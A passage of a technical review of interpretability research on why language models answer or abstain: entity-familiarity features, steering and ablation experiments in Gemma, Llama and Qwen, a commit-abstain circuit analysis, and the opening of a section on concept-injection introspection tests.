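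*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) also provides causal evidence, from more than one pair of names. Of the twelve models it tested, only Gemma-4-12B refused without any intervention. The well-known athletes this model refused to describe were mostly those its internal activity marked as less familiar. Steering along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered the rate on unknown ones from 73% to zero. Familiarity therefore controls whether this model refuses, as it does in Haiku. But the experiment doesn't show that familiarity works by suppressing a separate refusal circuit that is on by default.

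Familiarity with an entity does not guarantee that the same model will answer correctly. When it did answer questions about the most popular tenth of entities in a larger Polish set, only a quarter of its answers were correct, and for the least popular tenth none were.

Misfires can't explain every hallucination, because some models hardly ever decline to answer. In the study of Polish athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers, though a third of the questions were about people who did not exist. A familiar name can't have switched off a default in those cases. Either these models have no working default, or their signal to abstain is too weak to affect the reply.

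No published study appears to have counted misfires directly. To do so, researchers would need a model that declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar, and a large set of questions about familiar people that it answers wrongly. They could then set the recognition features to zero on each question and count how many false answers turn into abstentions. They would also need to repeat the test on questions the model answers correctly. If correct answers turned into abstentions just as often, familiarity would be a general condition for answering and would not distinguish false answers from true ones.

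## Features for known and unknown entities in Gemma

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, but Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features in Gemma 2 2B that are active for names the model recognises, and others that are active for names it doesn't. A feature for unrecognised names has the larger effect on refusals, so explaining why Gemma declines to answer begins with a feature that is on.

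### Sorting entities and scoring features

The researchers took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director, and had Gemma complete sentences about each one. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. The labels depend on what the model could recall, not on how famous the entity is. The researchers acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can guess a fact about an entity it doesn't know, or miss the few facts tested about an entity it does know.

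The features come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input, here the residual stream at one layer, instead of predicting an MLP's output. Google had already released a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2.

For each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active on the last token of a name. If $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities that activate it, its two separation scores are

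$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}.$$

For example, a feature active on 80% of known songs and 10% of unknown ones would have a "known" score of 0.7 for songs. The researchers wanted features that worked for every type of entity, so they computed the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off from about layer 9 of 26.

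The best "known" feature was in layer 13 and the best "unknown" feature in layer 15. A small change to a name can switch which one activates. For example, misspelling "Michael Jordan" as "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" feature instead of the "known" one, as does changing the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" to "Turquoise Submarine".

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured how well the two features separate known from unknown entities, using 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had held back for testing. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a feature ranks a randomly chosen known entity and a randomly chosen unknown one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Averaged over the four entity types, the "known" feature scored 0.874 and the "unknown" feature 0.745.

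The "unknown" feature misses many unfamiliar names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, it was active 53% of the time, and the "known" feature 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the equivalent features were active 76% and 13% of the time.

Token probability explains very little of these features' activity. Ferrando and colleagues tested this because unfamiliar names may be made of improbable tokens, and the features could simply be responding to that improbability. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token never exceeded 0.07 in the three models they studied.

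### Raising the signal and removing it

To test the effect on refusals, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B-IT, the version finetuned for chat, 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the model by adding $\alpha v$, where $v$ is a feature's decoder vector, to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The strength $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual vector.

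Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Raising the "unknown" feature brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity, while raising the "known" feature lowered them only slightly. The researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layers and strengths, which helps to separate the effect of the "known" and "unknown" features from that of any large disturbance. Steering could also reverse individual replies. The unsteered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers raised the "known" feature. It refused to answer about a well-known basketball player when they raised the "unknown" feature.

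The model's response depends heavily on the strength of the intervention. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model gave Berlin without steering and only "Germany" at a strength of 100. At 200, its response was that it had no access to such information. At 500, the output described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it was a garbled instruction about baseball.

The researchers also removed the "unknown" direction, $v$, from the model. They subtracted the part along $v$ from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write in that direction. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction, because the edit removes it instead of forcing it to an extreme value. However, the edit also removes anything else the model writes along $v$, and the paper reports no matching edit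 with random directions.

The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the "known" feature did not reduce refusals.

The two features came from the base model, which Google had trained only to predict text. Although the autoencoders had never processed the chat model's activity, the features affected its refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that finetuning connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Such a signal is useful for predicting text even if the base model never refuses, since the likely next words depend on whether the model has facts about the name. If Haiku developed in the same way, its recognition features could predate its default to decline, and finetuning would only have had to add the default and connect the features to it.

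### A signal of ignorance

Explaining why Haiku answered a question about Michael Jordan requires mentioning the "can't answer" features that were silenced. But an active feature may be enough to explain why Gemma declined to answer about an unknown player. That feature would appear in an ordinary list of active features, so finding it would not require a second prompt.

Gemma also differs from Haiku in its usual behaviour. In one of Che and Li's tests, the unsteered chat model abstained on 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities. It answered the other two-thirds, although they contained nothing familiar that would switch off a default to decline. If Gemma has such a default, it is much weaker than the one in Haiku. Raising the "known" feature may have had so little effect because there were fewer refusals to remove. That doesn't explain the result in Llama, which refused most questions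 about unknown entities before any steering.

The contrast with Haiku isn't complete, because Haiku's "unknown name" features are also active for unfamiliar names and make it more likely to decline. Conversely, Gemma's "unknown" feature could itself be a default that is active for any name unless recognition suppresses it. The feature is inactive on nearly half of the new songs, which counts against this, although other features may respond to the names it misses. The "known" feature is two layers earlier, so researchers could easily test this directly by raising it on an unfamiliar name and checking whether the pre-activation of the "unknown" feature falls. Ferrando and colleagues report no such test, so nobody has shown what keeps the "unknown" feature inactive when Gemma processes "Michael Jordan".

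### How the signal may block recall

The "unknown" feature may itself be a suppressor. Ferrando and colleagues first traced how Gemma recalls a fact. Each attention layer is made up of separate units called heads. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token and copy them to the position where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

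These heads paid much more attention to known names than to unknown ones. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for the name is

$$\frac{q \cdot W_K x}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $x$ is the residual vector at the name, $W_K$ is a matrix that produces the "key" by which other positions find it, $q$ is the query from the position of the answer, and $d$ is the length of the key. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ changes the score by $\alpha\,(q \cdot W_K v)/\sqrt{d}$. If $q \cdot W_K v$ is negative, the "unknown" feature makes the head look elsewhere, and less information about the entity reaches the answer.

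Steering had the predicted effects. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and raising the "known" feature increased it. The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones, using 100 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the "unknown" feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In Llama, the "unknown" feature lowered it significantly more than all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the best "unknown" feature did so for only one of the ten, although the next best did so for nine.

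These attention tests used a steering strength of 100 for the Gemma models, far below the 400 or more that produced the refusals. Che and Li's calibration implies that a strength of 100 raises the "unknown" feature in the 2B model by about 28. The highest value they recorded without steering was 31.7, so the attention tests stayed much closer to normal conditions than the refusal tests did.

Weaker recall doesn't fully explain a refusal, because a model that fails to find a fact can still guess. The paper does not trace the remaining steps from the "unknown" feature to the refusal. The feature may promote the refusal directly, or the chat model may decline when little information arrives from the name. In the second case, the refusal would depend partly on the absence of the usual facts.

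If recognising a name also redirects attention in Haiku, its attribution graphs would have missed the effect, because they hold attention fixed.

### What the features do at ordinary strength

Che and Li asked whether the features matter at the values they normally take. They first repeated the steering with a strength of 400 on a larger set of questions, and judged the replies with a language model that agreed closely with human raters. They counted a reply as an abstention only if it gave no real answer. Abstentions rose to 79%, compared with 92% when they used the original method of searching the same replies for set phrases. Strong steering therefore does increase abstention, but somewhat less than "close to 100%" suggests.

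They then set the "unknown" feature to a chosen value at the last token of the name only.

| Change to the "unknown" feature | Abstentions before | Abstentions after |
|---|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| Same high value (118), at the name only | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| High but natural value (15.5), at the name only | 37.0% | 38.5% |

A value of 15.5 is higher than about 95% of the values the feature takes without intervention, yet the change of 1.5 points could be due to chance. Judging by the table, much of the original effect also seems to have come from the tokens after the name, where the added vector can affect the reply without acting through entity recognition.

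In another test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the "unknown" feature's value from an unknown entity to its known partner reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. The same copying with the "known" feature reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

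The "known" feature did no better at explaining correct recall. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual vector from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of this difference, so the relevant information was present at that token. Copying only the "known" feature's value recovered none of it.

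Che and Li tested whether these results arose because edits at one token are too weak to change a reply. They set a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value at a single token, and refusals rose by 29 points. But single-token edits can still understate a component's role. Zeroing the same direction at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. The small effect of resetting the "unknown" feature at the name is therefore compatible with the large effect of removing its direction from the whole model.

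Che and Li did find a clear effect with a broader measure of familiarity, the difference between the average residual vectors for known and unknown entities. This direction combines many features. Giving unknown entities the value that known ones have along it removed 61% of the gap in abstentions. Gemma does seem to use information about whether a name is familiar when it declines to answer, but the single "unknown" feature carries only a little of that information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same edit removed just 7% of the gap, while the reverse edit, giving known entities the value for unknown ones, reproduced 89% of it.

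A direction that runs from "known" to "unknown" can't show whether the model responds to a signal of ignorance or to the lack of a signal of familiarity, because moving towards "unknown" is the same operation as moving away from "known". Individual features can distinguish these possibilities, since each is either active or inactive, but the features researchers have isolated in Gemma are too weak at their natural activation values to do so.

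### Features that predict wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. They used chat models, left out every question the model refused, and read the features at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. For each feature they calculated

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{correct}} - \bar a_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{wrong}}}},$$

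where $\bar a$ is the feature's average activation before correct or wrong answers, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of answers. A large value in either direction means that the averages differ by more than the spread would lead one to expect.

In Gemma 2B IT, an older model, the best feature for detecting errors had an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions about films, cities and songs. The researchers left out questions about players because the model refused nearly all of them. In ordinary text, the error-detecting feature is active where information is missing, such as in a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The researchers found similar features in Gemma 2 9B IT.

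This suggests a different kind of hallucination from the Karpathy case, where recognition had inhibited the features that would have stopped the false answer. In Gemma, a feature associated with uncertainty tends to be more active before wrong answers, but the model answers anyway. The problem would then be a warning with too little influence on the reply, and a search for a suppressed default would find nothing. But the researchers report no steering with this feature, so it may accompany errors without being able to prevent them.

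### Other models and other languages

Later studies usually find a signal that separates known from unknown entities, but disagree about whether it controls the reply. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined the same chat model and found a feature in layer 22 that was active for 88% of invented entities and no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. The feature is so close to the output that little computation is left for it to influence, so this result doesn't contradict those for layer 15. But it shows that a feature can be active because a name is unfamiliar and still have no role in the refusal. A direction built from average activity separated real from invented entities perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less.

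In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it had no effect on whether the model refused when it should. Ablating 200 features together raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered correct answers from 8% to zero. Because the model gave so few correct answers before ablation, this is a poor test of how it handles things it knows.

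The peer-reviewed evidence is more favourable to steering. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted a direction from questions to Llama 3 8B about real and invented celebrities, then applied it to seven other subjects, including proteins, airports and law. Steering towards "known" or "unknown" changed how often the model invented facts, and moderate strengths left most of its correct answers intact. When asked about the early signs of the invented "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the unsteered model listed headaches and numbness, while the steered model replied that there was no such disorder.

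Ardoin and colleagues also trained a classifier on questions that mention a name but require no knowledge of the person, such as one asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie". It performed near chance on the original questions, so the signal they found just before the reply seems to depend both on whether the name is familiar and on whether the question requires facts about the entity. That signal is closer to Haiku's "known answer" features than to a feature read at the name.

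In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train the effect of such steering into a model's weights, so that the model doesn't need to be steered while it runs.

Most of this work is in English. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B to separate sound questions from ones with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". In the layer where results carried over best between languages, a classifier trained on English was 89% accurate on English questions and 79% accurate on Khmer ones, so the signal is partly shared between languages. The chat model may not make full use of this signal in its replies, since its score on false-premise questions in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44% when the researchers hinted that a premise might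 be false.

An informal 2026 experiment, posted on a web forum without peer review, steered the Gemma 2 2B base model in English and Arabic using 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Forcing these features on at twice their normal strength in the English sentence about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, but at five times normal strength the probability was only 1.6%. In Arabic, forcing them on at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28%, but doubling the strength cut it to 5.2%. The author concluded that the Arabic circuits tolerate less steering, although doubling the strength of features for the Eiffel Tower caused no similar drop in Arabic.

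The experiment covers only a few names, and it doesn't isolate recognition. The features for Jordan include whatever links him to basketball, which would explain why steering produced his sport, whereas in Haiku it produced an arbitrary one. A control also failed, because removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about as much as removing the same number of random features. The experiment used a base model, which has no trained habit of refusing, so it doesn't show whether an "unknown" signal can make a chat model decline in Arabic.

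## Evidence that models lean towards answering first and abstain late

The Haiku and Gemma studies started from names and looked for features that respond to them. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues investigated why models answer questions that have no available answer. They started from the model's choice between answering and abstaining, and worked back to the parts of the network that influence it. They conclude that a signal to abstain is usually present, but acts late and is often too weak to outweigh an earlier push towards answering. If they are right, a model can invent an answer even when nothing has been switched off.

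### Measuring the choice before the first word

The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. Let $z_c$ be the highest logit of any answering token and $z_a$ the highest logit of any abstaining token. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = z_c(x) - z_a(x).$$

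A positive margin means the model starts to answer, and a negative margin means it starts to abstain. The margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then switched to abstaining.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the margin is also a sum:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_c - u_a) \cdot c_k(x).$$

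Here $c_k$ is the output of one attention head or one MLP, and $u_c$ and $u_a$ are the vectors the model uses to compute the logits of the two tokens. The small remainder $\kappa$ comes from the original token vector and constant terms. A component pushes towards answering if its $v_k$ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. The sum is exact only if the final rescaling of the residual stream stays fixed.

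In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27, while those in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73. Without the layer 19 contribution, the margin would have been −0.33, although this subtraction ignores how later layers respond to layer 19. The benchmark labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but "yes" is not an unreasonable reply.

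### Two kinds of error

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin separated the two kinds of question with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a minimum of 0.640 across combinations of model and benchmark. The models therefore have some information about whether a question is answerable, but they still answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

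They also declined 29% of the answerable ones. Averaged over the ten models, the balance between the two errors varies by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable, but the model answers | Answerable, but the model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided doesn't contain it | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 10% | 42% |

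Overall, these models don't lean towards answering. Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions and answered fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones. A weak abstention signal can't explain that result. The signal must be too strong or respond to the wrong questions. When Nguyen and colleagues describe a lean towards answering, they mean the order in which the components act.

### Sorting components with gates

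To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each candidate head and MLP a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training in two versions, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close them.

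A gate on an irrelevant component moves in the direction of the pressure. If a gate stays open under pressure to close, the researchers call the component commitment-promoting. If it stays closed under pressure to open, they call the component abstention-promoting. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label at least eight times.

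The resulting circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. About a quarter of its components are MLPs. When the researchers summed only the circuit's contributions, the total had the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

The two labels are easy to misread. Training opens or closes a gate according to the difference

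$$\text{diff}_k = \text{mean of } v_k \text{ on answerable questions} - \text{mean of } v_k \text{ on unanswerable questions}.$$

A component is labelled "commitment-promoting" if the difference is positive and "abstention-promoting" if it is negative, regardless of which way the component pushes. The first row below is the paper's example, and the second is invented.

| Component | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Likely label |
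|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards answering, most of all when it shouldn't | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| Pushes towards abstaining only when it should | 0 | −2 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the second row works properly as a warning, but the procedure would probably group it with the components that promote answers. The labels therefore depend at least as much on whether a component helps the model distinguish the two kinds of question as on which reply it favours.

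### When abstention reaches the output

The running total of contributions through the layers doesn't depend on the labels. On unanswerable questions, the total rose until about 80% of the way through the network, whether the models went on to answer or correctly abstained. It then fell sharply when they abstained, but when they gave false answers it kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling.

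The positions of the labelled components also fit this pattern, though less clearly. In the first 60% of the layers, two models had no abstention-promoting components, and the other eight had between 1.4 and 6.6 commitment-promoting components for each abstention-promoting one. By 80% of the way through the layers, the ratio was between 1.1 and 3.4, and it was close to even in both Gemma models.

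The model may detect the problem well before the late push towards abstaining, because $v_k$ measures only what a component writes directly towards the two competing tokens. The "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B could contribute almost nothing by this measure and still cause a later component to favour an abstention. The same applies to Haiku's recognition features.

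Nguyen and colleagues also chose candidates for gating by their direct contributions, so they may have missed components that affect the output mainly through other components. When they quadrupled the number of candidates in three models, the circuit grew by only one to three components, which makes it less likely that they missed many.

### What removal and amplification changed

The researchers then removed each group of components and counted how many decisions changed on held-out questions.

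| Group removed | Abstaining became answering | Answering became abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

The first row's apparent agreement with the expected result depends heavily on two models. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, removing the abstention-promoting components switched 53% and 45% of decisions from abstaining to answering. In the other eight models, an average of about 9% of decisions switched in each direction, and in four of those models more decisions switched to abstaining than to answering.

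In the second row, removing components that supposedly promote answers made every model except Gemma 3 4B answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive. They suggest that these components help keep answerable and unanswerable questions separate, and the fall in AUROC supports this explanation, since removing an equal number of random components lowered AUROC by only 0.069. The labelling method also makes the result less surprising, because components selected for telling the questions apart may include some that make a model abstain.

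The definition of an answer may also contribute. Every token outside a list of 17 counts as an answer, even an irrelevant word from a badly damaged model, so any severe damage would tend to turn abstentions into answers. Reading the replies after the removal and counting how many are coherent answers could help separate the two explanations.

Amplifying components gave more consistent results than removing them. When the researchers multiplied the output of commitment-promoting components by up to 3, the share of answerable questions that the models declined fell from 32.0% to 21.0%, and the share of unanswerable questions they answered rose from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying abstention-promoting components had the opposite effect, with the models declining 41.5% of answerable questions and answering 19.7% of unanswerable ones. The pattern held in all ten models, so on average each group does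 shift behaviour in the direction its name suggests. The paper describes random controls for the removals but not for the amplification.

Amplifying the commitment-promoting components a thousandfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones by the same factor did not eliminate false answers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee an abstention. However, in eight of the ten models the rate of false answers returned to within about two percentage points of where it had started. In those models, amplifying either group this much left the model "answering" almost everything it had answered before, and sometimes more. A component scaled up a thousandfold swamps the rest of the residual stream, so whichever component it is, the next token will probably be outside the list of 17 and so count as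 an answer. The results at moderate strengths are better evidence because they are less likely to be distorted in this way.

### Suppressed, or present but too weak

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions, and its results are the strongest evidence that models have a usable signal and fail to act on it. The classifier decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The circuit's components therefore carry information that is lost when the model adds up their contributions.

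In another of the paper's examples, Ministral 3B was given a passage about an election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. When asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, it replied that Labour's had not. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, clearly favouring abstention, but the full margin was +1.37, in favour of answering. The other 95% or so of the network's components made the difference, each presumably contributing a little.

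This differs from the account of Haiku, in which recognising a name silences a default to decline. A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let $b$ be a model's general lean before it takes account of the particular question, $r$ the effect of recognising something familiar, and $w$ the strength of any warning that an answer is unavailable:

$$\Delta = b + r - w.$$

Suppose two models both give a false answer with a margin of +2. The first leans towards declining, with $b = -3$, but recognition adds $r = 5$ by switching off its "can't answer" features. The second leans towards answering, with $b = 3$, and a warning subtracts only 1. Setting $r$ to zero lowers the first model's margin to −3, so it declines. The second model still answers because its $r$ was already zero. It would decline only if the warning were at least three times as strong.

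The contributions Nguyen and colleagues measured can't show which model is the better description, because the smallest unit in their analysis is a whole head or MLP. An MLP's contribution is a sum over many features, and a silenced feature adds nothing to it. For example, an MLP's "can't answer" features might contribute −8 on an unfamiliar name, but only −3 if recognition silences some of them. Another MLP might contribute −3 because its features received little input to begin with. In both cases the measurement shows an abstention signal that was present but too weak. Haiku's behaviour on the Michael Jordan question would look like this, since some of its "can't answer" features remained weakly active.

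The removal experiment gives some evidence against suppression in the ten models. If the commitment-promoting components worked by suppressing a default to decline, removing them should have made the models abstain, just as inhibiting recognition made Haiku decline in a case where it had invented a paper by Karpathy. But only 3.4% of decisions changed from answering to abstaining. The removal was crude, though, because taking out a whole head or MLP can also remove the input that a default needs to be active.

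The questions also differ. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, so they would exclude a wrong answer to the request for a paper by Karpathy, which has several right answers. Recognising a name helps little with most of their questions, since a model can be familiar with the Labour Party and still have to notice that a passage contradicts the question. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on abstention by whether the cause is an ambiguous query, a limit of the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values, and places the suppressed default in the knowledge group. Abstaining because a document is missing or a research problem is unsolved may involve different mechanisms from abstaining because an athlete is unfamiliar.

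The point of measurement is less of an obstacle, because Nguyen and colleagues measure the margin just before the first token of the reply, and Lindsey and colleagues explained that same token in their graph of Haiku's apology. Both accounts could therefore be true of one model. Recognition might suppress part of a default early on, and the remaining abstention signal might then be weaker than the push towards answering.

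A test that Che and Li call downstream rescue could show whether recognition features permit an answer by silencing the "can't answer" features. Researchers would first inhibit the recognition features on a question about a familiar person, so that the model declines. They would then hold the "can't answer" features at the low values they had before the inhibition, while keeping recognition inhibited. If the model answers again, recognition had been working by silencing those features. If it still declines, recognition was mostly working in some other way. Che and Li warn that a single test can miss a component's role, because several components may carry the same information or may all be needed together.

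### A small model that attempts an answer by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) argues that the default differs between models. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. It refused only questions about recent events, and answered all 296 questions about earlier facts, 156 of them wrongly.

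Nearly all the questions about recent events name a year, and the refusals almost always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, which corresponds to a positive $b$ in the formula above, and abstains only when something, apparently the date, triggers a refusal. The model seems to lack an effective trigger for obscure facts.

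Kazei examined the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features. One feature that promotes the opening word "As" was active before every refusal and before 49% of the wrong answers. Its average activation was 268 before refusals and 93 before wrong answers. About half of the wrong answers are therefore consistent with a signal that was present but too weak to produce a refusal. In the other half the feature was at zero, and the study doesn't determine why. This type of autoencoder keeps only the 50 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a zero may mean only that 50 other features were stronger.

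Kazei found no comparable feature that marks wrong answers, and takes this as a sign that wrong answers come from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when a fact is missing. This is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity at that point, and because Haiku's recognition features don't mark false answers either.

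Kazei steered a model by pushing its residual stream towards refusal just before the reply began, using 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the push was about as large as the residual vector itself, 97% of the replies opened with refusal words, but only 30% were refusals. For example, the model had named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*, and after the push it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. Random pushes of the same size had much smaller effects. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without steering, produced refusals 37% of the time.

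A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. Removing the refusal did not reveal facts the model had been withholding. In this model, the direction seems to control how the reply begins and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

The margin's sign predicts undisturbed replies well, but it shows less about interventions, because making an abstaining token rank first may produce only the opening of a refusal. The list of abstaining tokens also has to suit the model. "As" is not among the 17 tokens that Nguyen and colleagues used, so their margin would have counted most of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals as answers.

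### The default may depend on training

Kazei contrasts Qwen3 with Haiku and Gemma 2, describing the latter two as declining by default. This overstates the evidence for Gemma 2, since Che and Li found that the model answered most questions about unknown entities.

Both studies include Llama 3.2 3B. When it failed to give a correct answer about recent events, it refused 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for Gemma 2 2B and 37% for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei therefore places it with the models that decline by default. Yet Nguyen and colleagues found that it answered 51% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and it was one of the two models with no abstention-promoting components in the first 60% of its layers. Either its default differs between recalling facts and reading a passage, or a late abstention signal can be strong enough to produce a very high refusal rate. Kazei did not look for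 suppressing features in Llama, and one can't tell from a high refusal rate alone whether the model declines by default or responds to a strong cue such as a date.

The date can't be the whole explanation. On PopQA, a general set of factual questions, Llama refused 63% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B and the larger Qwen3-4B each refused less than 2%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suspects that training does. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that generates refusals for questions the model would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. But the families differ in many other ways, so a proper test would change only this stage within one family.

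Recent large models also vary widely in how readily they decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on each model's general readiness to decline than on whether a correct answer was available.

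## A default "No" that is silenced when a concept is injected

Nguyen and colleagues measured whole heads and MLPs, which were too large to show whether anything had silenced a default inside them. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, study individual features, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. When a researcher asks the model whether someone has tampered with its internal activity, it answers "No" by default, unless the tampering itself weakens the features behind that answer. This default is unrelated to missing knowledge.

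Jack Lindsey, who is named first on the Haiku study, and Emmanuel Ameisen, who is named first on *Circuit Tracing*, advised this work, so any resemblance to Haiku's default is not fully independent confirmation.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey devised the experiment for Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher first turns a concept, such as "bread", into a vector. To do this, Macar and colleagues give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", record the residual stream at the last token, and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words:

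$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h_{\text{baseline}}.$$

In the test, they add $\alpha v_{\text{bread}}$ to the residual stream at one layer, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. They mostly use layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4, which worked best in Gemma. They tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with or without an injection.

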